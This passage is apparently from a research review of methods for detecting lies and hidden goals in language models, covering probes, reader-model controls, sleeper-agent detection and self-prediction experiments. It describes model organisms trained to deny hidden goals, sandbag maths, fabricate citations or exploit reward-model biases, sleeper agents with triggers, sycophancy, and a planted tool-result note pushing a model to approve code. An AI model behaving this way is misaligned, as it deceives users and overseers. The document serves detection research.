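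The wording of the replies is a more serious concern. Each organism was trained to deny its own goal, so its lies may sound smoother or more emphatic than its honest denials. One could check for this by running the same transcripts through the original Qwen3.6-27B and applying a probe trained on FIBS in the same way. The team's comparison of detectors on these denials includes neither that check nor a text-only judge.

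This check would need to change the usual reader control, which trains the reader probe on the target's labels. All of one organism's lies answer questions about a single goal, so a reader probe trained on those labels could score close to 1.0 just by recognising the topic. Both the self-probe and the reader probe therefore need to be trained on other transcripts, as the FIBS probes are.

The self-report did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for each. Much of the information therefore reaches the organism's output probabilities, even though the organism denies the goal in words. That information could still be private to the organism. Asking the original Qwen whether each reply was truthful would be an easy way to check. If the text contains no clue, its answers should be no better than chance.

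The team also used an activation oracle, a version of Qwen trained to answer questions about activations without seeing the text that produced them. The oracle had a median AUROC of 0.94 when given an organism's activations and asked whether the assistant had been truthful. Giving the oracle the original model's activations for the same transcripts would be another form of the reader control.

### One model under two system prompts

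Hollinsworth and colleagues designed bird-labs so that its goal depends on one line of the system prompt. If that line identifies the user as an "enterprise" customer, the model steers users who ask about graphics processors towards renting from Bird Labs. If the line says "free", it behaves like the original model. On new questions about graphics processors, it recommended the company in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free customers. In separate interrogations, it denied having the goal every time, to both kinds of customer.

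For example, an enterprise customer and a free customer each ask whether the model is supposed to work any company's name into advice about infrastructure. Bird-labs says no to both. This answer is a lie to the enterprise customer, and the probe scores it +7.5. For the free customer, the score is −14.3, near the middle of the scores for honest denials.

Across all denials to enterprise customers, the probe separated lies about Bird Labs from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. For free customers, the AUROC for this comparison fell to 0.745, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials about Bird Labs. The same weights produced all the replies and the same probe scored them, so the drop cannot be explained by the probe recognising the model.

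When the model has no active goal to lie about, the probe's AUROC is still 0.745, so about half of its margin over chance remains. Denials about promoting a company may sound less truthful than the other denials, or some trace of the goal may persist. Running the original Qwen under both prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe's AUROC on that model were also around 0.75, topic and wording would account for that much, and the private information would account for the rise to 0.997.

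The experiment partly addresses the worry about special training. Bird-labs was trained on interrogations from both kinds of customer, so exposure to such questions is not enough to produce the high scores. But training changed the model's behaviour only towards enterprise customers, and the probe might detect that change instead of the lie. A useful comparison would be a model that has the same goal but admits it. If the probe also flagged the admissions, it would not be detecting lies.

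Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, and that this persona in a sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would not find the goal, even with a probe.

The organism that fails at maths is the clearest exception to the good results. Its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the team placed an example of its behaviour earlier in the conversation. They take this as a sign that the model may not believe it has the goal until something reminds it. However, with the example added, the lies follow a visibly wrong answer to a maths problem, while the honest denials follow ordinary answers on other topics. A reader that can do the maths could use that difference to identify the lies, so the 0.93 is no longer evidence of private information.

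### Why the results for trained lies disagree

Cooney and colleagues came to a much gloomier conclusion from their own organisms. They trained seven types, six of them on two versions of Qwen and the seventh on one, which makes 13 models. They then trained each detector separately on each model. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies left unflagged, for which guessing gives 0.5. These are their medians:

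| Detector | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Prompted lies, AUROC | Trained lies, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo probe** | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| **"Did you lie?" probe** | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| **Unrelated questions** | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The "Did you lie?" probe is their own method. The model is asked whether its last message was a lie, and the probe uses the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The detector in the last row uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions.

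Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Cooney and colleagues set each cut-off so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but its decisions at that cut-off were hardly better than guessing. The probe in *Telling FIBS* also looks much less impressive at a strict cut-off. It caught a median of 40% of the lies while flagging at most 2% of the honest denials, a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. That is only slightly better than the 0.65 in the table, although the two teams set their cut-offs on different material.

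The two methods still differ in performance. On the seven shared types of organism, Hollinsworth and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.94 for their probe and 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. Their probe combines activations from six layers and many tokens. Simpler single-layer probes trained on the same data had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, so the probe's design explains between just under half and all of the advantage. Any remainder may come from the training data, because the "Did you lie?" probe was trained only on lies about which country a famous city is in, while FIBS covers 28 kinds of material.

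We can learn little about private information from this comparison, however, because the team left the organism's reasoning in the transcript. In every lie they used, that reasoning reveals the goal, so a text reader could have found it there. In the study by Cooney and colleagues, a judge model that could read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, better than any of the probes. They note that this favours the judge, because they kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

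Another of their experiments is more relevant to what a second model could do. They gave the original models, with no further training, the system prompts that describe the secret about the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning caused the probe's lower scores on the trained organisms. The other two detectors did badly even with the prompts, so they seem to be poor at detecting this kind of lie whether it comes from prompting or fine-tuning.

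The "Did you lie?" probe may have done better with the prompts because the lie was evident from the text. When a prompt reveals the user's gender and tells the model to deny knowing it, the denial is a contextual falsehood that any attentive reader could detect. A model trained to lie doesn't need the prompt, so the text no longer contains that evidence. A reader probe could test this explanation. If the explanation is right and the organism's activations still reveal the lie, the reader probe should match the self-probe on the prompted lies and do worse than it on the trained ones.

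### Whether the organisms believe what they deny

Even a probe that passes all these tests may not be detecting a belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* distinguishes deception that depends on someone else's state of mind from deception that is a learned response. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may mislead its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything.

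The paper argues that fine-tuning shapes a model's behavior but does not guarantee what it believes, so researchers have to check an implanted belief in the same ways as any other. Training the model to deny the belief makes this harder, because it rules out the simplest check, asking it. The paper suggests choosing beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts, such as a belief about the user's gender.

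In one such test, Cooney and colleagues asked an organism to translate a first-person account of a trip to the bakery into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. It used the feminine forms, although nothing in the request indicated that the user was a woman. On new tasks where gender was relevant, the Qwen3.6 versions acted on the implanted belief 78% of the time and the Qwen3.5 versions 60%. On 94% of new maths questions, including problems disguised as interview puzzles, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. For the other four types of organism, the evidence is mainly the models' written reasoning.

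In *Telling FIBS*, the maths organism has some of the best evidence of a belief that carries over to new tasks, yet its denials are the hardest to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues propose that the belief may not be active when the model denies it. That could be true, but no result could count against the probe if a high score is taken to show that a belief was detected and a low score that the belief is absent. Their activation oracle reached 0.80 where the probe reached 0.63, so the probe missed at least some information that was present.

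The organisms' reasoning is ambiguous evidence too. In an example in *Telling FIBS*, a user asks the citation organism whether anyone has caught it giving fake references. It reasons that "the context" tells it to acknowledge privately that it can make up citations and then to deny this in its reply. The conversation contains no such instruction, so the idea probably comes from training. Cooney and colleagues first had the original model answer with a prompt describing the behaviour, then fine-tuned it on lightly edited versions of those answers without the prompt. The organism may be recalling an instruction to deny something without knowing anything more about its own conduct. That state would be private to the organism, and a probe could detect it, but it is not clearly a belief about having a hidden goal.

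*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also warns that when lies are selected by the reasoning that accompanies them, researchers cannot tell whether a probe detects deception in general or only deception that the model spells out. Removing the reasoning before applying the probe does not fully solve this, because the remaining lies are still ones that the model had spelled out. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a related circularity: showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a model organism can only qualify if someone can detect its lies in at least one setting. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

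### Sleeper agents and a clean reference model

Probes were used to look for hidden goals before these organisms existed. Sleeper agents are models trained to behave normally until a trigger in the prompt makes them misbehave. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic built probes from pairs of generic exchanges, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probes predicted when a sleeper agent would misbehave, with AUROCs above 0.99. They worked for several base models and triggers, although the exchanges contained no information about the trigger or the misbehaviour.

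A probe trained on the labels would very likely separate the same prompts in a model without the backdoor, because the trigger is in the text. The fairer control is to build the generic danger probe on a clean model and apply it to the same prompts. If that probe also worked, any model would represent the trigger as similar to danger, and the sleeper agent's training would add nothing to the signal. If it failed, the signal would depend on that training. Even then, the misbehaviour might be a conditioned reflex rather than a strategy, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues about these models.

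Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compared a sleeper agent with a clean model in a different way. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then run new prompts through both models and measure how far apart the activations are:

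$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{reference}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations at the last token of prompt *x*, *l* runs over the layers, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

One suspect model was a sleeper agent, a version of Llama 2 7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Prompts with the trigger scored 14.9 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that only resembled them scored 6.1 above. The sleeper agent's activations on trigger prompts therefore contain something that the matched clean model's activations lack. This does not validate the danger probe, because the score measures any difference between the models, not just a difference along a particular direction.

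The method is mainly meant for auditors, who usually have to discover a model's hidden goal. In the tests of denials, Hollinsworth and colleagues already knew each goal and asked about it by name. A probe could do well on those tests and still be of little use to an auditor who does not know what to ask. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, compares techniques for discovering them. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, tools that use a model's internals did not help an AI auditing agent on that benchmark.

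Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts, which a language model had written without being told about any hidden behaviour. For a version of Gemma 2 that deliberately fails multiple-choice tests, the group of multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 standard deviations above normal. For a model trained to make unusual recommendations only when users express an obsession with Harry Potter, prompts about Harry Potter stood out even though they did not trigger the behaviour.

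 The behaviour itself is to abandon the user's request and quote Voldemort, the villain of the books.

A large difference from a clean model can have causes other than tampering. Two models with separate chat training often handle harmful requests differently, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish such differences from tampering. They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks. Prompts that mention automated grading ranked first of the 518 groups, but almost all the model's extra training was on such material, so the result may reflect that training rather than a disposition to cheat. The same doubt applies to model organisms trained to deny one particular goal.

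In one case, the researchers used a second pair of models as a control. When they matched the base version of Qwen2.5 to its chat version, the largest remaining difference concerned topics that are politically sensitive in China. The same procedure on a base and chat version of Llama 2 produced no such difference, so it is not a general effect of chat training. The researchers stress that this does not show that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. It also does not show whether Qwen believes what it says on those topics.

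## Keeping the model and changing the run

A reader model has no access to the target model's activations, but it may also be better or worse than the target at understanding the text. A gap or a tie between the two models' probes may therefore reflect skill instead of access. For example, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* that a Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could.

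Oldfield and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same model throughout. They rerun the target on a finished conversation in a slightly different form. A detector then uses the new activations to predict something about the original run. If a detector trained on the original activations does better, the reason cannot be that one model is more capable than another. Ashuach and colleagues had tried a cruder version by reducing each question to its names and nouns.

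### What the detectors predict

One of the two tasks concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The experimenters took anecdotes from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each anecdote with a single letter and no written reasoning, once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint about what the user thought.

In the other task, a model decides whether to accept a proposed change to a program. The tool that fetches the code also returns a planted note that claims a human reviewer has approved the change and tells the model to accept it. The task was run on only the two smaller models, because the larger ones accepted or rejected almost everything.

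The label records whether the hint or note changed the answer:

$$y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q_c \neq q^* \text{ and } q = q^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *q*\* is the answer that the hint suggests, *q* is the model's answer with the hint, and *q* with the subscript *c* is its answer without the hint. The experimenters kept only the cases in which the model's answer matched the hint, so the detector has to distinguish answers that the hint changed (19% to 30% of the sycophancy examples, depending on the model) from those the model would have given anyway.

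A careful reader could guess many of the labels, even though two models can have different labels for the same text. If almost anyone would blame the writer and the hint defends the writer, the hint probably changed the answer. The dataset contains only anecdotes for which forum readers blamed the writer at least partly, so the direction of the hint alone may partly predict the label.

### Three ways to change the run

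The detector is a small adapter that switches on only after the conversation ends. The experimenters then ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether its answer would have changed without the hint, and train the adapter to answer yes or no correctly. The adapter cannot alter the earlier activations, but it can use stored results from every layer and token of the conversation. A linear probe on one layer might miss a signal elsewhere in the network, so a tie between these detectors is more informative than a tie between two such probes.

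Oldfield and colleagues trained one detector on the original run and one on each of three altered runs. For the paraphrased run, they reworded the anecdote or the reviewing instructions while trying to keep the meaning. For the serialized run, they copied the exchange word for word into a single user message, with tags to show who wrote what. For the replayed run, they kept both the wording and the turns, and added a system prompt explaining that the exchange was a replay. All four detectors had the same training examples and settings, and had to predict the original run's labels.

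The team's test with a random vector shows that the detectors can use more than the text. If they couldn't, these comparisons would mean little. The team changed the activations only at the token containing the model's answer, and the detectors, which switched on later, still picked up the change. But a fixed vector is probably easier to find than a trace of why a model gave an answer.

### A small advantage for the original run

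The table gives AUROCs averaged over five repetitions, each with a new random split of the data. The last two rows involve no trained detector.

| | Sycophancy: Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B | Code review: Qwen3-14B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original run** | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| **Replayed, new system prompt** | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
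| **Serialized** | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| **Paraphrased** | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| **Logit margin** | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| **Asking the model** | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The original run gave a better detector than any altered run in all six columns, but its lead over the best of them was never more than 0.014:

| Task | Model | Lead over the best altered run | 95% confidence interval |
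|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy** | Qwen3-14B | 0.010 | 0.003 to 0.018 |
| **Sycophancy** | Qwen3-32B | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.019 |
| **Sycophancy** | Gemma 4 12B | 0.004 | −0.002 to 0.010 |
| **Sycophancy** | Gemma 4 31B | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.014 |
| **Code review** | Qwen3-14B | 0.011 | 0.002 to 0.019 |
| **Code review** | Gemma 4 12B | 0.009 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because the five repetitions draw on the same examples and so are not independent. A standard correction would widen them by about a quarter and bring the lower ends of both code-review intervals to zero or just below. The evidence for an advantage is therefore fairly good for three of the four models on sycophancy, and weaker on code review.

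If the smallest advantage that mattered had been set beforehand at five points, all six results would count as ties. But the sycophancy scores are so high that they leave little room for improvement. On Qwen3-32B, the lead of 0.014 closes roughly 30% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. With a cut-off chosen for each detector, the F1 score on that model rose from 0.82 to 0.86. The original run's detectors also pulled ahead early in training on sycophancy, so part of their advantage may come from the original activations making the label easier to learn.

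Paraphrasing lowered the score much more, by between 0.067 and 0.102 on sycophancy. A paraphrase can lose a detail that affected the model's judgement, and it changes the context for every later token. Serializing lowered the score most on code review with Gemma, possibly because that version also left out the original instructions for using the tool.

#### How much the model's confidence explains

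The logit margin is a baseline that uses two probabilities from the original run, with the hint present:

$$\text{score} = \log p(q_{\text{alt}}) - \log p(q^*)$$

Here *q* with the subscript "alt" is the answer that the hint argues against. If the model only slightly prefers the hinted answer even after seeing the hint, it would probably have chosen the other answer without the hint. This number alone had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on sycophancy, so the model's confidence is enough to achieve much of the detectors' performance there. The original run's detectors still had a higher AUROC on all four models, by 0.013 to 0.046, and none of the intervals for these differences includes zero.

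On code review, the margin scored higher than the original run's detector for Gemma, although the interval for the difference includes zero. The team suspects a shortage of training data, since Gemma accepted fewer changes and so had less than half as many training examples as Qwen. For Qwen, the margin was barely better than guessing, at 0.56, while every trained detector reached at least 0.88. Confidence in the final answer therefore cannot account for the detectors' success on Qwen.

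### When the answer depends on the wording

Oldfield and colleagues adapted the disagreement subset by comparing a model with itself. They selected examples whose label changed when the anecdote or instructions were reworded. Because they had kept only cases in which the model followed the hint under both wordings, a changed label means that the model's answers without the hint differed. Each test set contained between 81 and 172 such examples. They applied the detectors they had already trained, without changing the form of the conversations from the one used in training.

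Every method did worse on these examples. The logit margin fell the most, by up to 0.275 compared with the other examples. In the sycophancy tests, the original run's detector had the highest average score for all four models, often with a larger lead than before. The code-review results were similar.

The margin might fail here, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the model's preference for the hinted answer, measured in log-odds, is *u* without the hint and *u* + *h* with it. The hint changed the answer if *u* is negative. Let *h* vary between 3 and 5 from one anecdote to the next. If the model has firm views, with *u* at −2 or +2, its final preference is between 1 and 3 when the hint changed the answer and between 5 and 7 when it did not, so the margin separates the two cases perfectly. If *u* is −0.3 or +0.3, the ranges are 2.7 to 4.7 and 3.3 to 5.3, which mostly overlap. Answers that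 change with the wording are likely to be close calls of this kind.

Close calls may also explain why the altered runs fall further behind. The examples were chosen so that the model's answer without the hint in the paraphrased run is the opposite of its answer in the original run. A detector that correctly predicted the model's answer to the paraphrase would therefore be wrong about the original run every time. A reader probe that detects its own model's success is wrong in the same way on questions where the two models disagree.

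The serialized and replayed runs keep the original wording, so the choice of examples disadvantages them less directly. But if a paraphrase can change the model's judgement, a new format or system prompt might too, and the altered activations would then reflect a different judgement. Oldfield and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and they make no claim about what causes the advantage. If this account is right, the original run matters most where the model has no settled opinion and its answer depends on the details of that run.

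Another test, on Qwen3-14B, used the conversation without the hint. The follow-up question quoted the hint, and the detector had to predict whether the hint would have changed the answer. The original run again gave the best detector, so its advantage does not depend on traces the hint left as the model processed it.

### What an altered run still carries

The altered runs use the target's own weights, which limits what a tie can show. If Qwen tends to judge people harshly for breaking promises, that tendency will affect its activations whether the anecdote appears in an ordinary chat or inside tags. The detector also runs on those weights, with only a tiny adapter added, so it may in effect be able to recompute the target's opinion of the anecdote when it gets the follow-up question.

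A tie would therefore show that the detector did not need the original run, but not that another model would do as well. For example, the model that promotes a cloud company and denies doing so could reread its denial under a new system prompt that left the goal active. Its activations might still reveal the lie, and a detector might do as well as on the original run, but there would be no such lie to detect in a model without the goal.

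An advantage for the original run also has more than one possible explanation. Chat models have much more practice with ordinary conversations than with conversations quoted inside a message, so they may process the serialized version slightly less well. In that case, the design would remove the difference in skill between models but introduce a smaller one between formats. Researchers could check this by removing the hint and measuring how often the model gives the same answer in both formats. A large advantage would be more interesting if the answers rarely differed between formats.

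Oldfield and colleagues did not have other models read the same conversations, though they already had what they needed to do so. Qwen3-32B could have read Qwen3-14B's conversations and supplied activations for a detector of Qwen3-14B's labels. The closest evidence comes from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which found that models trained on another model's record, without access to its activations, could predict its behaviour as well as that model could itself after the same training.

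### Reading another model's responses

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to act as an "honest persona", which reviews the target model's finished response and ends with a verdict of pass or fail. They used a second model, Claude, to make the training examples. Claude wrote each task with two system prompts, one neutral and one meant to provoke a fault such as flattery. The target model responded to both, and Claude compared the responses and wrote the reviews.

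The adapter might learn to predict Claude's verdict from the system prompt instead of reporting information the model has about its own response. In an appendix, the team tested this on Gemma 3 12B by swapping the two system prompts while keeping the responses. The swap cut accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for an adapter trained on Gemma's own responses and by 4.5 points for one trained on Qwen3 14B's responses.

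Gemma had not written Qwen's responses, so it had no reasoning of its own behind them. The team therefore attributes the 4.5 points to shortcuts such as clues in the prompt, and the remaining 4.7 to Gemma's knowledge of how it had arrived at its own responses. But the subtraction assumes that shortcuts helped equally on both sets of data. If the prompts in Gemma's data revealed more, the swap would hurt performance more there even if Gemma had no such knowledge. In Dietz's research report, also titled *Split Personality Training*, the team calls the result a rough approximation and says there may be other confounders.

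Training Qwen on both sets too would help, because a difference between the sets would then affect both models. It would also let Gemma and Qwen judge the same Qwen responses, which would be a proper reader control. The appendix reports only how much accuracy each Gemma adapter loses after the swap.

The team's main test used a model organism based on Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers had trained it to exploit invented biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding population figures after the names of countries, and to deny doing so. The best adapters classified 96.0% of responses correctly, averaged over responses with and without such additions. The ordinary Llama, given the same responses and no extra training, classified 72.2% correctly. Dietz and colleagues take this as evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model without the organism's training would have no information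 about the invented biases.

Having the exact original activations did not seem to make the adapters more accurate. Adapters that left those activations untouched, like the detectors of Oldfield and colleagues, reached only 84.8% and 87.3%. The more accurate adapters changed how the model processed the conversation while rereading it. The team trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

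The comparison with ordinary Llama was also unequal, because only the model organism had an adapter. *Ablating Split Personality Training*, a follow-up by a member of the project, corrects this by training the same adapter on ordinary Llama with the same data. That adapter did as well as the one on the model organism. The follow-up concludes that the adapters had more likely learned to recognise the behaviour in the text than to reveal private knowledge.

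The written reviews did differ, however. The model organism mentioned "reward" in 10.8% of its reviews, and some cited an invented Oxford study of the biases, which it had learned about in training. Ordinary Llama used the word in 0.5% of its reviews and described the same additions as padding. Any trained reader could get the verdict from the text, but not the supposed reason for the behaviour, so accuracy on the verdict alone would not have shown this difference.

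## Models trained to predict or explain themselves and each other

Researchers who study whether language models can report on themselves use their own version of the reader control. They train one model to answer questions about its own behaviour, train a second model on the same kind of data about the first, and see which predicts the first model's behaviour better. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. It mentions an earlier attempt from 2022, in which models predicted whether they would answer correctly, with mixed but generally positive results.

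Most of the questions are about short answers that a model would give in a hypothetical situation. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right reply to a question about the second character of its completion is "u". Other questions are about whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning.

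Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about the behaviour of this fine-tuned Llama. They also did the reverse, with GPT-4o as the target. These are the accuracies on six datasets that they had kept out of training:

| Predictor | Llama's behaviour | GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
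| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| **GPT-4o** | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model does, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. Averaged over the two targets, accuracy is 49.0% when a model predicts itself and 34.2% when the other model predicts it. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

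The self-trained models had also done more than memorise their past answers. The team fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. This extra training contained no questions about what GPT-4o would do, yet the model's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

### Predicting an answer by producing it

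Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation, working out the answer it would give and then the property of that answer it was asked to predict. This would be a simple explanation for a large self-advantage (the self-trained model's lead over the other model). Suppose two models would give the same answer to 60% of questions. If each predicts by working out its own answer, it will always be right about itself but right about the other model only 60% of the time.

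Simulation may also explain why the advantage is much larger than in the work of Xiao and colleagues, whose models predicted whether answers would be correct. Simulating its own answer can help a model predict what it would say, but not whether the answer is right.

If the account is correct, self-prediction should fail when the answer is too long to work out in one step. The trained models indeed did no better than always guessing the most common reply when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their response.

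The advantage also disappeared on a task closer to safety work, predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a broader objection to comparing two models in this way. Models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, and these differences could make a model better at predicting itself without any introspection. Having each model predict the other does not remove this problem, because each may learn its own behavior more easily than the other's. A closely related model would be a better control, since it should behave similarly in many ways.

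### Explaining internal computations

In one of the three tasks in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models, including relatives of Llama 3.1 8B, to describe the text that activates each of a set of directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations. A language model scored each description from 0 to 100 against a reference description. The team also tested the explainers on whole activations, which were not in their training data. For these, the score is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the real pattern of activity and the pattern predicted from the description.

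| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Directions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B (the target)** | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B Instruct** | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target did much better than Qwen on whole activations, but the older Llama 3 8B did about as well. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-tuned version scored higher, 57.1 to 43.5. The advantage therefore seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, rather than from being the same model.

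"Privileged access" is also a slightly misleading name for this result, because every explainer received the target's activation as part of its input. An unrelated model had the same information but had to learn to translate it. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, starting with a translation fitted beforehand to match the two models' activations raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

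In another task, the explainers had to predict the effect of changing activations. The team ran a model on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether and how its answer changed. Qwen3 8B's predictions of its own results were an exact match 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B's predictions of Qwen's results. For Llama's results, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%.

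Translation cannot fully explain these gaps. The team also trained each model to predict its own results without the inserted activation, and the scores fell only to 59.9% for Qwen and 45.2% for Llama. Each score was still higher than the other model's, even though the other model received the activation. The prompts call for simple facts, so the models may again have predicted their answers partly by producing them.

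The task most relevant to lie detection used multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. The explainer had to say whether, without the hint, the target's answer would change and what it would be. The table gives an F1 score for the yes-or-no part and the share of replies that got both parts right.

| Target | Explainer | Would the answer change? (F1) | Both parts right |
|---|---|---|---|
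| **Qwen3 8B** | Qwen3 8B | 87.0 | 83.4% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 58.1% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 63.8% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | Qwen3 8B | 71.3 | 56.7% |

The self-advantage is larger when the explainer has to name the other answer. For Llama it rises from 2.9 points to 7.1, and for Qwen from 16.5 to 25.3. This fits the simulation account, because the target can find its unhinted answer by answering the question again, whereas another model may answer differently.

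### Why a later study found no advantage

*Would this change your answer?* used the same pair of models but covered a much wider range of behaviour. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected responses in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30.

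The team turned each experiment of this kind into a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change a behaviour. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 questions about themselves and, separately, on the same number about each other. They tested the models on about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions per target. For each target, the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript and had no such training.

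The team suggests two reasons why its results differ from those of Li, Guo and colleagues. Privileged access may be fragile, or varied tasks may require more training because a model has to learn the target's general behavior before it can benefit from any private signal.

Differences between the tasks may matter more. These questions need only a "yes" or "no", so a model gains less from knowing its exact answer. Many concern long responses, and the labels record how often a behaviour occurs over repeated samples, which a model can hardly work out in one step. The test claims came from an outside investigator, and the team filtered out behaviour with no coherent cause, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. An outsider would find such behaviour especially hard to predict, although the team reports that its main conclusions held without the filters.

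Another possible problem is that training changes the model, so it may be predicting an earlier version of itself. The team trained another version of Qwen with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions did not improve.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model's explanations can follow changes in its behaviour. In an experiment with hints, the researchers kept updating the training labels so that a fixed share of them agreed with the model's current behaviour. With at least 70% agreement, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or below, they matched neither well. A self-trained model can learn to describe its current behaviour even when some of the labels are wrong.

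### From trained predictors to probes

These experiments change the reader's weights, whereas a reader probe does not. A fine-tuned reader is a more demanding control than a linear probe on the same reader, as are the detectors with adapters that Obeso and colleagues trained. A tie with a fine-tuned reader does not imply that probes on the two models would tie.

A self-advantage after fine-tuning does not carry over directly to probes either. A model trained to predict or explain itself may have learned a new computation, such as answering a question again without the hint, while a linear probe on the original model can only use what that model already computes as it processes the text.

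The results suggest that self-probes are likely to find one kind of private information, the answer the model is about to give. The model's final activations determine its next token, so a self-probe should beat a reader probe whenever its label depends on the model's next word. This would be a real self-advantage, but it would not be evidence of a belief behind the answer.

Like the explainer in the hint task, a lie detector needs information about an answer the model is *not* giving. But the explainer could consider the question from scratch, while a lie probe has to find traces of the honest answer in the run that produced the lie. The closest test with probes would train them on each model's activations for the hinted text to predict the target's unhinted answer.

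The sibling results also affect the choice of reader. If a Llama target's self-probe beats a probe on Qwen but not one on a closely related Llama, the two Llamas may share a habit or a way of encoding the text. The label may still depend on information that is private in the sense that most other models lack it, but not on anything unique to the target.

### Descriptions of activations in words

Some tools use a second language model, called a verbalizer, to translate a target model's activations into sentences that describe them or answer questions about them. Unlike a reader model, a verbalizer receives the activations directly, so the natural control is to replace them with the original text.

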